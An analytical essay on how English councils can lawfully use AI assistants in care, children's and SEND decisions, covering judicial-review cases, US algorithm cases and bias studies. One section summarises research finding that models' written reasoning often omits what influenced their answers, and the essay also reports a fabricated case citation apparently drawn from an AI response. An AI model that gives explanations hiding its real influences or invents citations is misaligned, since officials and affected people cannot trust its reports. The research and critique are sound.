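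A tax judge has given a good example of using an AI draft without giving up authorship. In the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), Judge McNall decided a dispute about disclosing documents. McGurk, in *Use of AI in the Tribunal*, quotes his statement that he had used AI to summarise the documents, had treated the summaries "only as a first-draft" and had satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use AI for legal research. According to Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*, he considered the case suitable because everything he needed was on paper and he did not have to judge anyone's honesty or credibility. A care assessment is less suitable by that reasoning, because much of it depends on what the social worker saw in the man's home and whether she believed him when he said he was fine.

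An October 2026 case shows that a written record of a decision can contain something its author never checked. A senior prosecutor decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that her record of the decision referred three times to a Court of Appeal judgment that does not exist. A more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later, and the false citation came to light only after the Crown Prosecution Service disclosed the record to the boy's lawyers in October. The High Court called the first prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error did not affect the outcome. The judgment does not establish where the citation came from, but the Guardian reported that it understood the source to be an AI response to an internet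 search.

Most reasons borrowed from an AI draft will be harder to spot, because they will contain nothing false. A court might notice that the letter relies on a fact the official never mentioned in her notes, that 30 other letters share its key sentence, or that she cannot explain it when asked. Before she signs, the official can check for this herself by closing the draft and writing down in two sentences why she is refusing. If she cannot, or if her sentences give different reasons from the letter, the letter does not yet contain her reasons.

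### Whether a model's explanation shows what drove its answer

An official can ask the assistant why it recommended refusal, but its explanation may not be accurate. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and all of them will explain an answer afterwards. Researchers have tested whether these accounts reflect what influenced the model.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) tested whether two models' written reasoning mentioned a hint that had probably changed their answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When they switched to the hinted answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out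 the hint, so a detailed explanation was not evidence that the model had disclosed what influenced its answer.

Hiring is closer to the kind of judgement that officials make. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks asked models to choose candidates for interview and varied only details that signalled race or sex. When the instructions included realistic information about the employer, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%, mostly in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning did not mention race or sex as a factor. Each explanation could look sensible, and the researchers found the pattern only by comparing many decisions.

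Better models contradict themselves less. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) tested models on pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the same question with the rivers reversed. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave an argument for each answer. This kind of unfaithful reasoning appeared in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini, a small model, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. The low figure shows consistency only on simple factual comparisons, and in the Anthropic experiment the same model usually didn't mention the hints it had used.

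The most favourable evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether reading a model's explanation of one answer helped an observer predict the model's answer when the facts changed. The study covered 18 models and 7,000 altered versions of questions about health, business and ethics. On a scale where 0% meant no help and 100% meant perfect prediction, the explanations scored between 11% and 37%. Between 5% and 15% of them were badly misleading. A model's explanation therefore helps to predict its behaviour, but an official cannot tell from reading an explanation whether it is one of the misleading ones.

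None of these experiments used care assessments, and most tested models older than the ones a council could buy in December 2026. Planted hints are also artificial, but in real use an AI assistant is given many things that could act like hints, such as a supplier's prompt, a manager's note that money is tight or the previous year's refusal. If one of these changed the recommendation, the explanation might not mention it.

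Psychologists have long found that people give sincere explanations that leave out what influenced them, so a defender of these tools could reply that human explanations are unreliable too. But courts ask an official to state a justification, hold her to it and test it against the evidence, without requiring a full account of her thinking. She can also give a witness statement, and may face consequences if it is dishonest. None of this works for a model, which will produce a different explanation if somebody asks the question differently.

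This comparison suggests that an official may properly treat a model's explanation as a proposed argument, check it against the file and adopt it if she agrees. The argument then becomes her reason, and it hardly matters whether it describes what happened inside the model. She should not treat it as proof of why the model recommended refusal, or tell a claimant that it is. Adopting a sound argument also won't reveal bias in which cases the model recommends for refusal, so the council has to test the tool on groups of cases as well.

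### *Loomis* and *Houston Federation of Teachers*

American courts have considered what a person can demand when a secret algorithm contributes to a decision. They applied the constitutional right to due process, which has no exact equivalent in English law, but the contrast between two of their rulings helps to show when it matters how a tool reached its output.

Eric Loomis, the defendant in *State v Loomis* (2016), pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The court received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The scores put him at high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company that made COMPAS treated the weights behind the scores as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of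 a score he could not examine.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Mr Loomis could check the answers about himself that the program used, many of which came from public records, and the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court said judges may consider such scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must identify other factors that independently support the sentence. It also required every score to come with written warnings, including that the method is secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies suggest the program may rate minority offenders as higher risk than it should.

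In *Houston Federation of Teachers v Houston Independent School District* (2017), a school district rated teachers with scores that a software company calculated from their pupils' test results. It used low scores to justify ending teachers' contracts. The company kept its equations and source code secret, and the district did not check the scores itself. The district also did not readily correct mistakes, because recalculating one teacher's score could change everyone else's. The federal judge held that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right, and allowed their due process claim to go to trial. He rejected their separate argument that using the scores was irrational. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

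The main difference between the cases was how much the decision depended on the score. Mr Loomis's judge could justify the sentence without COMPAS, by pointing to the crime and his record. A Houston teacher who lost her job over a low score could not check the score and had no other reasons to examine, so she could not check the decision. Mr Loomis could also correct a mistake in his answers, while a teacher could not find out whether anyone had made a mistake. However, the Texas court ruled before trial, so it decided only that the teachers had a case worth hearing.

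*Loomis* is the less convincing of the two. Mr Loomis could not tell from checking the answers that went into COMPAS whether the program weighted them sensibly, and a judge who is warned that a score may be biased still does not know how far to discount it. The trial judge also said afterwards that he would have passed the same sentence without the score. An English court would treat such a later assurance with the caution shown in *Ermakov*. A council would be in a stronger position if its official had written down independent reasons before anyone complained.

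### A refusal in two versions

Suppose the social worker has checked the assistant's draft and still believes the man with dementia is not eligible. The assistant's first attempt at the key paragraph might read as follows.

> We have carefully considered all the information provided, including your health, your daily routine and your family's views. While we recognise that you experience some difficulties, we have concluded that they do not have a significant impact on your well-being. You are therefore not eligible for support.

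The council could send this paragraph to almost anyone. It doesn't mention any difficulty, resolve any disagreement or include anything the man could correct. The version below should be adequate under *Porter*, although it is still short.

| Adequate version | What the sentence adds |
|---|---|
| "I accept that you have early dementia and that, because of it, you cannot reliably make meals or get to your chess club without help." | It tells him which parts of the legal test he has met, so he knows that the dispute is only about impact. |
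| "You miss lunch about twice a week, but you make your own breakfast and supper, and your weight has not changed since January." | It gives the evidence on both sides. If he has in fact lost weight, he can prove it. |
| "Your daughter worries that you are becoming isolated. I gave this weight, but you see two friends every Thursday and told me how much you enjoy it." | It answers the main point against the decision, which the councillors in *Dover* failed to do. |
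| "For these reasons, I do not think the impact on your well-being is significant at present." | It connects the conclusion to the facts and makes clear that a person reached it. |
| "The council can choose to help people who are not eligible. I have not recommended this because the free lunch club in your street has a place for you." | It shows that she considered the council's discretion, which the Home Office failed to do in *Hippolyte*. |
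| "If you lose weight or stop seeing your friends, please contact us, because either could change my view." | It helps him judge whether a new request might succeed. |

A good AI assistant could write the adequate version too, and the man would have no way of telling. The letter would give the social worker's reasons only if she had checked his weight record, thought about what his daughter told her and decided that Thursdays with his friends were enough. If the assistant had made up the claim that his weight was steady and she had not noticed, the more specific letter would be worse than the generic one, because he would be more likely to believe it.

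## Applying the tests to social care decisions

Under the Care Act 2014, an adult goes through several stages, from the first assessment to a weekly sum of money. An AI assistant can contribute at every stage. At some stages the council mostly finds facts or applies a rule, but at others it must make a value judgement that it cannot leave to the assistant.

### The stages of an adult's case

Section 9 of the Act requires the council to assess what needs the adult has, how they affect each aspect of her well-being, what she wants to achieve in daily life and whether care could help her achieve it. The council must involve her, any carer and anyone else she names. It must carry out the assessment even if it expects to find that her needs are slight or that she can pay for her own care.

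Regulations made in 2014 require the assessor to have "the skills, knowledge and competence to carry out the assessment in question" and appropriate training. Where the adult's condition calls for it, the council must also consult someone with expertise in that condition, and a deafblind person must have a specially trained assessor. The regulations do not allow a council to send less experienced staff just because an AI assistant can write a professional-looking assessment, though the council may be tempted to. An untrained assessor who visits a woman with a rare neurological illness may not know what to ask, and the assistant can only summarise the answers to the questions the assessor asked.

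The council then decides under section 13 whether the needs are eligible. The 2015 eligibility regulations list ten outcomes, including eating properly, dressing, keeping up relationships and using local facilities. An adult counts as "unable" to achieve an outcome if she cannot do it without help. She also counts as unable if doing it alone causes her significant pain, distress or anxiety, endangers someone's health or safety, or takes her significantly longer than normal. A draft that describes a woman as "independent with dressing" may therefore be wrong in law even if she dresses without help.

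The regulations do not define "significant impact". Government guidance gives the phrase its everyday meaning and tells councils to consider whether there is an "important, consequential effect" on the adult's daily life, independence and well-being. The regulations also cover an impact that is only "likely", so it need not have happened yet.

After that, the council must give the adult a written record of the assessment and of the eligibility decision, with reasons. If the council is going to meet her needs, it prepares a care and support plan under section 25 and must take reasonable steps to agree it with her. The plan includes a personal budget under section 26, which states what it will cost the council to meet the needs and how much of that she must pay.

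| Stage | Fact | Rule | Value judgement | What an assistant may prepare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | What she can do, what hurts and who helps her | Cover every aspect of well-being and involve her | Which difficulties matter most in her life | A transcript, a summary and a list of topics the conversation missed |
| Eligibility | How long dressing takes and how often she misses meals | At least two of ten outcomes, and the definition of "unable" | Whether the impact on her well-being is significant | The evidence for and against each outcome, linked to the recording |
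| Written record | What the assessor found | Give her a copy with reasons | None that the assessor has not already made | A letter drafted from the assessor's own reasons |
| Care and support plan | Which services exist and what relatives will do | List the needs and how the council will meet them | Which arrangement suits her | Several options with timings |
| Personal budget | Hours and prices | The sum must cover the needs the council has to meet | How much help is enough | An indicative sum and the arithmetic |

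The table's columns are not strictly separate, because an assessor can make a value judgement by choosing how to describe a need. Elaine McDonald could not safely get to the toilet at night, and Kensington and Chelsea had paid for a night-time carer to help her use a commode. In 2008 it decided to supply incontinence pads instead and cut her weekly funding from £703 to £450. According to the judgment published by the National Archives, the lawfulness of the cut depended on how the council had described her need. The council had to provide help if she needed it to use the commode, but it could consider cost and offer pads if her need was to urinate safely at night. The courts found that the council had at first broken its duty, because its own assessment described her need as help to use the commode, but they upheld the cut from the date when later reviews described it as urinating safely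 at night.

An AI assistant that rewords "needs help to reach the commode at night" as "needs continence support at night" could therefore cost someone £253 a week. The assessor has to read the description of each need as carefully as the conclusion.

A prompt that lists which kinds of help count as care carries a similar risk. Suffolk County Council stopped funding holidays, and later outings and recreation, for two disabled brothers. It lost in the High Court in *BG (R on the application of) v Suffolk County Council* because it had taken too narrow a view of the needs that the Care Act covers.

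### *Savva* and a formula that only began the decision

The closest English precedents on software and care concern resource allocation systems, which are formulas that award points for each need and convert them into an indicative budget, a first estimate of what a person's care will cost. *Resource Allocation Systems and the duty to assess* (Garlick, 2011) describes the usual sequence. The adult fills in a multiple-choice questionnaire, sometimes with help from staff. The council adds up the points, reduces them where relatives already provide care, and looks up the total in a table. Someone then plans the care and checks whether the budget will cover it.

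Rafaela Savva was 70 and lived in a basement flat in Kensington. She had survived a stroke and had diabetes, arthritis, poor eyesight, and heart and breathing problems. The High Court's *Savva, R (on the application of) v Royal Borough of Kensington* (2010) records that the formula gave her 16 points in July 2009, worth £82.91 a week. The council adjusted this to £132.56 and then to £170.45. In November, after a week in hospital, she scored 28 points, worth £112.21, which the council adjusted to £142.02. A panel of two managers thought this was still too low, particularly for preparing meals, and raised it to £170.45, the amount she had been getting before.

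Her points had gone up by 75% but the formula's raw figure by only 35%, because the formula set budgets by comparing her score with other people's instead of paying a fixed amount per point. Her barrister argued that this imposed an unlawful cap, because once a council has accepted that a need is eligible, it must meet that need in full, however little money it has. The judge accepted that principle but rejected the argument, because the council had used the formula as a starting point and then considered what she needed. The council's own barrister seems to have recognised that the case against the council would have been at least persuasive if it had based its decision solely on the formula.

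Ms Savva won because the council had not given adequate reasons for her budget. In its letter, the council told her only that her allocation would stay the same. No legislation then required reasons for a personal budget, but the judge held that fairness required them, since without them she could not tell whether £170.45 was enough for someone with 28 points. On the first day of the hearing, the council produced a statement from a manager explaining that July's budget had been generous and had allowed three hours or more a week for shopping. The judge treated this late account with caution and quashed the decision. He did not find the sum irrational, and agreed with the council's barrister that setting a budget is "an art rather than a science".

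The Court of Appeal agreed with him on both points later in 2010. It held, in a passage that Garlick quotes, that when a council turns a right to services into money, "the recipient is entitled to be told how the sum has been calculated". It thought a short explanation would often be enough, and in her case it would have accepted a list of the services, the time assumed for each and the hourly cost.

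The adjustments to the formula's figures matter as much as the ruling. An official who had adopted the formula's November figure would have given Ms Savva about two-thirds of what the panel thought she needed. In July, the formula's unadjusted figure was less than half of the final budget.

### *KM* and the check that makes a formula lawful

The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of KM) v Cambridgeshire County Council* (2012) concerned much larger sums. KM was 26, had been born without eyes and had autism, learning difficulties and several physical illnesses. Cambridgeshire accepted that all his needs were critical and offered him about £85,000 a year, but he wanted £120,000.

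Lord Wilson divided the council's task into four questions: what KM's needs were, whether the council had to arrange services to meet them, what those services were, and what they would reasonably cost. Under the older Act he was applying, a council could consider its resources when it answered the second question. The Care Act has replaced that local discretion with national criteria. The third and fourth questions correspond closely to the care plan and the personal budget. Even under the old law, a shortage of money at those stages did not excuse a council from its duty, and only allowed it to choose a cheaper service that would still meet the need.

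Cambridgeshire had built its formula by analysing payments to 260 people and attributing part of each payment to each need. One point was worth £455 a year, and the maximum of 55 points was worth £61,000. KM scored 62, so the council used a second calculator for people who need a carer awake at night, two carers at once or a carer with specialist skills. This added £6,000 at first. The council and KM's solicitors then jointly commissioned a report from an independent social worker, who costed the family's wishes at £157,000. That included £92,000 for 14 hours of paid care a day at £18 an hour. The council reran the second calculator, assuming 14 hours a day, and got £24,000, which brought the offer to £85,000.

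The court held that the council could use both calculators, but only to find a starting point. Lord Wilson considered it crucial to have a "realistic nexus" between needs and points and between points and costs. It was also crucial that the council then cost the necessary services "in a reasonable degree of detail", so that it could judge whether the indicative sum was too high, too low or about right.

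Lord Wilson criticised the council's explanations. KM's mother had told the council that the family would provide no unpaid care, and the council did not believe this but never told her so. It also thought the report's figure of £157,000 was manifestly excessive, and did not say so. KM's solicitors spent five months asking how the council had arrived at £85,000 before they got a full answer. Even then, the council had not given its own estimate of what his carers should reasonably cost, and Lord Wilson thought it should have.

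All seven justices still ruled against KM. The council's evidence in the litigation had filled the gaps, and any errors had probably helped him. If the council had allowed for a reasonable amount of family care, the first calculator would have produced about £46,000. The court saw no point in quashing a decision that the council might replace with a less generous one.

In a more recent case under the Care Act, the council had no records to fill the gaps in its reasons. Feldon's *Why council was found to have breached Care Act needs duty* reports that a Croydon assessor decided a disabled woman of about 26 needed 96 hours of care a week and proposed a budget of £1,200. A funding panel allowed 35 hours and £437.50. The High Court heard that the panel took no minutes and that the family did not learn of the decision, or the reasons for it, at the time. Croydon later said that the assessor had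 overlooked the care her family gave. The court quashed the decision in 2022. The government's guidance now requires that people can fully understand how the council calculated both the indicative amount and the final budget.

### What the formula cases mean for an AI assistant

A council can rely on *Savva* and *KM* to defend an AI-generated estimate as a starting point, but it will need more to defend the final budget. Anyone could look up KM's 62 points in Cambridgeshire's tables and see why they produced £61,000. A language model may propose £180 a week without using any such table, so the council may be unable to show the realistic link between needs and money that Lord Wilson considered crucial. It could partly address this by comparing the model's estimates with a few hundred existing care packages that experienced staff had costed, as Cambridgeshire did with its 260.

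Lord Wilson's cross-check works only if someone first decides what help the person needs and then prices it. An assistant can easily make the check useless by estimating £180 and then drafting a care plan that costs £180. The two figures will agree, but only because the assistant fitted the plan to the sum.

Garlick suggests why councils might not check carefully for a discrepancy. The standard method for setting the price of a point held back about 20% of the money for later adjustments. Suppose a sample of people have 4,000 points between them and receive care costing £40,000 a week. Each point costs £10, but the formula sets the price at £8. Someone with 30 points therefore starts at £240, although similar people have been getting £300. She may well end up with £300 if officials make the adjustments, but otherwise the council saves a fifth. Garlick suspected that the savings from these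 systems might depend on officials not making the adjustments. He was a solicitor who acted for claimants, and he based his argument on the formula's design and anecdotal evidence. But a council could save money in the same way by leaving low AI estimates unadjusted.

### Home care cuts in Arkansas and Idaho

Two American states went further than Kensington or Cambridgeshire by letting formulas fix or sharply limit people's care. Both cases arose under Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes.

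In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into categories, each with a set number of hours, and nurses could no longer override the result. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Litigation later exposed mistakes in the software, including one that affected hundreds of people because it mishandled cerebral palsy.

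The claimants in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v Ledgerwood* (2017) did not need to prove any of those mistakes. They argued that the state had not properly told the public that it was replacing the nurses' judgement with an algorithm, so nobody could comment on the change. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from using the algorithm on the claimants, and in 2018 a trial judge declared the rule invalid on the same ground.

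*K.W. v Armstrong* concerned a statistical formula that Idaho used to set annual budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Their lawyer, Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, reported that people had suddenly lost 20% or 30% of their funding. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. It had thrown out about two-thirds of its historical records when building the formula, because the data was missing or made no sense. In 2015 a federal appeal court upheld an order protecting people's budgets, because the state's notices had not explained why they were being cut. In 2016 the trial judge held that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy the constitutional right to due process.

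English law has no close equivalent of the rule that decided *Ledgerwood*, so a claimant here would more naturally challenge the loss of the nurses' discretion as fettering. *K.W.* is closer to English law. The complaint about the notices is the same as Ms Savva's, and the realistic nexus required in *KM* would be hard to show for a formula built from the usable third of a state's records. The main difference is that the English councils successfully defended their formulas because officials had adjusted or checked the results.

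### Evidence on the tools social workers use

The fullest British study of AI in social work is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice?*, published in February 2026. According to Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), researchers interviewed 39 social workers who had used transcription tools, along with senior staff who bought or evaluated them, and grouped their answers by theme. CASCAIDr (2026), which advises people on their Care Act rights, reports that the study covered 17 councils in England and Scotland and that the interviews ran from spring to autumn 2025.

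The social workers accepted full responsibility for what the tools wrote. But their views of the tools' accuracy, and of what a "human in the loop" was supposed to do, varied significantly, according to a passage quoted in Parker's *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), written for the Probation Institute. This is a problem for a council that relies on staff review as its safeguard. If one social worker replays the recording and another skims the summary, the council cannot describe its review as a single process. Parker still thinks the tools could let social workers spend considerably more time with people. Interviews with 39 people can show what goes wrong and how staff respond, but they cannot establish how often the tools make errors.

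In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) of the London School of Economics took the real care records of 617 older people from a London council and made a copy of each with the person's gender swapped. He then had language models summarise both versions, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries (Local Government Lawyer, *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers*). Since only the gender differed, any consistent difference between the summaries came from the model.

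Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men, and was more likely to leave out a woman's needs or describe them in milder terms. In one case, working from the same notes, it described a man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, and a woman as independent despite her limitations and able to maintain her personal care. Meta's Llama 3 showed no sign of bias.

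Gemma's wording matters because "unable" is the legal test in the eligibility regulations. A manager or funding panel that read only the summaries might find the woman ineligible and the man eligible. The study did not test this, since no official made a decision from the summaries. Both models date from 2024, and councils may be using different ones. The difference between Gemma and Llama 3 suggests that this kind of bias is avoidable. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* quotes Rickman's call for rigorous testing of all such systems.

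Human review of AI notes seems to matter a lot to carers. Meers and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 1,127 carers in England, comparing their views of manual notes, AI notes reviewed by a person and unreviewed AI notes. According to slides from the Administrative Fairness Lab, where Meers works, people were "quite happy" with a digital scribe if a human checked its output, and strongly disliked having no human involved. These views have no bearing on whether a decision is lawful, but they suggest that a council will lose people's trust if the review turns out to be nominal.

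An AI assistant could help to cause faults that the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman already finds in cases without AI. In *London Borough of Croydon (22 000 071)* (2022), a woman complained about a reassessment. The Ombudsman found that the council had not properly considered her need for care at night, had not involved her properly and had fettered its discretion. Croydon agreed to apologise, pay her and reassess her.

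### One draft handled in two ways

The following case is invented. Joan Pask is 79, has severe rheumatoid arthritis and lives alone. A social worker visits her and records the conversation. Joan says that dressing takes her 50 minutes and hurts. She slipped in the shower in March and has washed at the sink ever since. Her son cooks five evenings a week, and on the other two she has toast. She has sung in a choir for 30 years but stopped going last winter because she can no longer climb onto the bus.

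The council's AI assistant produces this draft:

> Joan is independent with washing and dressing, although she takes her time. Her son supports her with meals. She has some reduced social contact. Her needs do not have a significant impact on her well-being. Outcome: not eligible. Indicative budget if support is agreed: £96 a week.

Suppose the social worker reads the draft between visits, corrects the spelling of the son's name and approves it. The decision has several legal faults. The draft treats Joan as able to dress, but under the regulations she is "unable" because dressing causes her significant pain and takes far too long. It also counts her son's cooking against her, although assessors should disregard relatives' help at this stage. Nobody with authority has considered whether the impact is significant, so the social worker has no reasons of her own to give in the letter.

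Joan's son complains. A manager concedes that she is eligible and writes that her budget will be £96 a week, "as calculated by our system". The council pays £24 an hour for home care, so £96 buys four hours a week. The manager has repeated Kensington's mistake in *Savva* by giving a sum without an explanation. He also hasn't worked out what care Joan needs, which is the check that saved Cambridgeshire. The £96 is based on the same draft that listed her as independent, so it probably allows nothing for washing or dressing.

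Now suppose the social worker writes two sentences of her own before she opens the draft, saying that Joan is in pain every morning and has stopped washing properly, and that the choir was most of her social life. When she reads "independent" in the draft, she sees that it conflicts with her notes and goes back to the recording. She finds that Joan is unable to achieve four of the listed outcomes: nutrition, hygiene, dressing and using local facilities. She then decides that the impact is significant, because the pain is daily, the risk of another fall has changed how Joan lives, and Joan has lost the company she valued most. She rewrites the finding and sends Joan a record with those reasons.

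For the plan, she asks the son what he can keep doing. He is willing to cook on three evenings but not five. Under section 18(7) of the Act, the council does not have to meet needs that a carer is meeting, so it has to cover only the other four evenings. She and Joan agree on the help below before she looks at the indicative budget.

| Help | Hours a week | Cost at £24 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Washing and dressing, 45 minutes every morning | 5.25 | £126 |
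| Evening meal, 30 minutes on four evenings | 2 | £48 |
| Companion for choir | 2.5 | £60 |
| Total | 9.75 | £234 |

The table is close to the list the Court of Appeal would have accepted in *Savva*. The social worker adds a note that the assistant's £96 was too low because it was based on Joan needing no help in the mornings. A separate financial assessment will determine how much of the £234 Joan pays herself.

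The assistant's help was lawful in the second version. The assistant saved the social worker from typing up the visit, and she could also have used it to find every mention of pain in the transcript or to add up the hours. She did not have to reject its conclusion, either. If Joan had still been able to shower, had dressed with only a little stiffness and had found another choir within walking distance, the social worker might lawfully have agreed that Joan was not eligible.

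### Children's social care

Decisions about children use a similar word for a much more serious question. Under section 47 of the Children Act 1989, a council must make enquiries when it has "reasonable cause to suspect" that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. Under section 31, a court can make a care order only if it is satisfied that the child is suffering or likely to suffer such harm because of the care the child is receiving or would receive, or because the child is beyond parental control. Section 17, which concerns services for children in need, has a lower threshold than either.

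An AI assistant may usefully put ten years of records into date order or find each occasion when a school raised a concern. But the social worker and her managers must judge whether the pattern gives reasonable cause for suspicion. Mistakes can do serious harm by raising a false concern or hiding a real one. If a mother says "he hits the table" but the transcript reads "he hits Mabel", the family may face an investigation because of a transcription error. The council may miss its only warning if the summary leaves out a child's remark that she doesn't like it when her uncle stays.

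A court that considers a care order hears evidence and can discover such a mistake. No judge checks the earlier decision on whether to start enquiries before it takes effect. Social workers may also read the record later and treat the error as fact. A council therefore has good reason to require staff to check statements about harm, and findings that there is no cause for concern, against the recording before acting on them.

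The less dramatic decisions about support need care too. Garden Court Chambers' *High Court finds Council unlawfully terminated disabled child’s social care direct payments* reports a case in which a council stopped a disabled child's payments. The child did not qualify for the council's services for children with serious disabilities, but might still have needed some social care. The judge found that the council's approach "simply precludes that question" and ordered a new assessment. An AI assistant could exclude the same question if its menu of outcomes had no option for other social care.

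## Applying the tests to education decisions

Councils in England also decide what help children with special educational needs should receive (Wales has a separate system). Under Part 3 of the *Children and Families Act 2014*, a council decides whether to assess a child, whether the child needs an education, health and care (EHC) plan, and what the plan should contain. It must then deliver the special educational provision in the plan. So far, councils have used AI assistants in this work mostly for drafting. Drafting is more than a clerical task because the wording of the plan determines what the council owes the child.

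### The rules that apply now

The 2014 Act remains in force, but the government intends to change the system the Act created. Fullerton and Dowling-Hussey's *Generational Reform to Special Educational Provision* calls the reforms announced on 23 February 2026 the most significant restructuring since EHC plans began. The headings of the Department for Education's *SEND reform child's rights impact assessment* include "Specialist Provision Packages" for children with complex needs. In the parliamentary petition *Protect legal right to support for children with SEND*, Chetwynd fears that generic packages could replace individual plans. The government replied in June that its proposals would strengthen legal duties, including a new requirement for schools to write individual support plans. The Commons debated the issue on 30 November, according to the MP Lee Dillon's *Keeping up the pressure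 on SEND rights* (2026).

No bill for the SEND reforms exists yet. Greensheets' *SEND reforms face potential delay* (2026) reports that Lucy Powell, the Education Secretary, told MPs in November that she hoped to publish one "very early on in the new year". It also reports that the delay could affect plans to introduce the reforms from September 2029.

The consultation also faces a judicial review claim, brought in May 2026 by a severely autistic child known in the proceedings as LLI, who wants the High Court to quash it. Her solicitors, Rook Irwin Sweeney, report in *High Court to hear legal challenge against Government's special educational needs reform consultation* (2026) that the court has ordered a "rolled-up" hearing, at which a judge considers permission and, if it is granted, goes straight on to the full case. On 25 November the parties were still waiting for a date. Councils must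 apply the 2014 Act until Parliament amends it, whatever the court decides.

### From the request to the decision on a plan

A parent, a young person or a school can ask the council for an assessment. *The Special Educational Needs and Disability Regulations 2014* set the time limits below, which run from the date the council receives the request, with some exceptions.

| Stage | Value judgement | Time limit | Reasons |
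|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to assess (section 36) | Whether the child has or may have special educational needs, and whether a plan may be necessary | 6 weeks | Required if the council refuses |
| Assessment | Whether the advice is good enough to decide on | None of its own | None at this stage |
| Whether to make a plan (sections 36 and 37) | Whether a plan is necessary | 16 weeks if the answer is no | Required whether the answer is yes or no |
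| Writing the plan (section 37) | Which needs, outcomes and provision to specify | 20 weeks for the final plan | No separate duty, but the council must attach the professional advice |
| Delivery (section 42) | None about how much to provide | As long as the council maintains the plan | None |

The first decision has a low threshold, because the word "may" appears in both parts of the test. In *Cambridgeshire County Council v FL-J* (2016), the Upper Tribunal described the question at this stage as provisional and predictive. The council does not have to be sure that the child needs a plan, since the assessment is meant to find that out. An AI assistant that looks for proof of need will therefore recommend refusing too many requests.

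Whether a child has special educational needs is partly a value judgement too. Under the Act, a child has a learning difficulty if he finds learning significantly harder than most children of his age, or if a disability hinders him from using the facilities schools normally provide. He has special educational needs if the difficulty or disability calls for special provision.

After the assessment, the council decides under section 37 of the *Children and Families Act 2014* whether a plan "is necessary", a term the Act does not define. In practice, much depends on whether an ordinary school could reasonably provide the help from its usual resources. Two experienced officers could disagree about whether a girl needs a plan if she copes in class only with a teaching assistant beside her.

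An assistant may set out the evidence for and against assessing a child, but only someone with delegated authority can refuse the request.

### Advice from people who know the child

Once the council decides to assess, the regulations require it to seek advice from the child's parent, the school, a health professional, an educational psychologist and social care. It must also ask anyone else the parent reasonably suggests. An AI summary of what a psychologist would probably recommend cannot replace any of this advice.

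The regulations let a council reuse existing advice, but only if the person who gave it, the council and the parent are all satisfied that it is sufficient. An assistant with access to old files could easily cause a council to break this rule by accident. If it summarises a psychologist's report from three years ago in the present tense, the draft will read as if someone had just seen the child, and the officer may not notice that nobody asked the parent whether the old report was sufficient.

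Psychologists might also use AI to write their advice. The Association of Educational Psychologists' *AI in Educational Psychology* (2026) tells members not to use generative AI for "cognitive work including formulating and hypothesising", which means working out why a child is struggling, or for any "value-based decisions". It bases this on the professional regulator's requirement that psychologists exercise their own judgement. The Association is a trade union as well as a professional body and says it wants to protect jobs, but the regulations support its position because they require advice "from an educational psychologist". If a model wrote the analysis and a psychologist only signed it, a parent could argue that the council never obtained that advice.

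### Why vague wording costs a child support

Under section 42, the council "must secure" the special educational provision specified in the plan. The barristers' chambers 11KBW describes this duty as absolute and non-delegable in its note on *R (HXN) v Redbridge* (2024). A council cannot defend itself by showing that it did its best, and a court may order it to comply. Hampshire nevertheless pleaded staff shortages in another case that year, according to 4-5 Gray's Inn Square's *R (L) v Hampshire County Council*.

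The usefulness of this strict duty depends on how the provision is worded. In *L v Clarke and Somerset County Council* (1998), which concerned the documents that EHC plans replaced, the High Court said that the description of a child's provision must be "so specific and so clear as to leave no room for doubt". It thought the document would very often have to state the hours per week. But in *E v Newham* (2003), the Court of Appeal accepted that some children's provision needs flexibility. The government's SEND Code of Practice, which councils must have regard to, says provision should normally be quantified by type, hours, frequency and the expertise of whoever delivers it.

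*Choosing AI for EHCP work?*, published by Imosphere, a company that sells software for these plans, compares a vague description of support with a specific one. The vague version offers "access to speech and language support as needed". The specific version describes a programme that a qualified therapist sets and reviews each term, and that a trained teaching assistant delivers for 20 minutes, four times a week. If the assistant leaves in January and isn't replaced, a parent with the specific version can prove how many sessions her son has missed. If she has only the vague version, the council can reply that he still has access to support and has not needed it.

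An AI assistant can make specific wording vague by summarising it. It can also weaken a psychologist's recommendation by changing the verb, for example from saying that a child "requires" daily help to saying that he "would benefit from" it.

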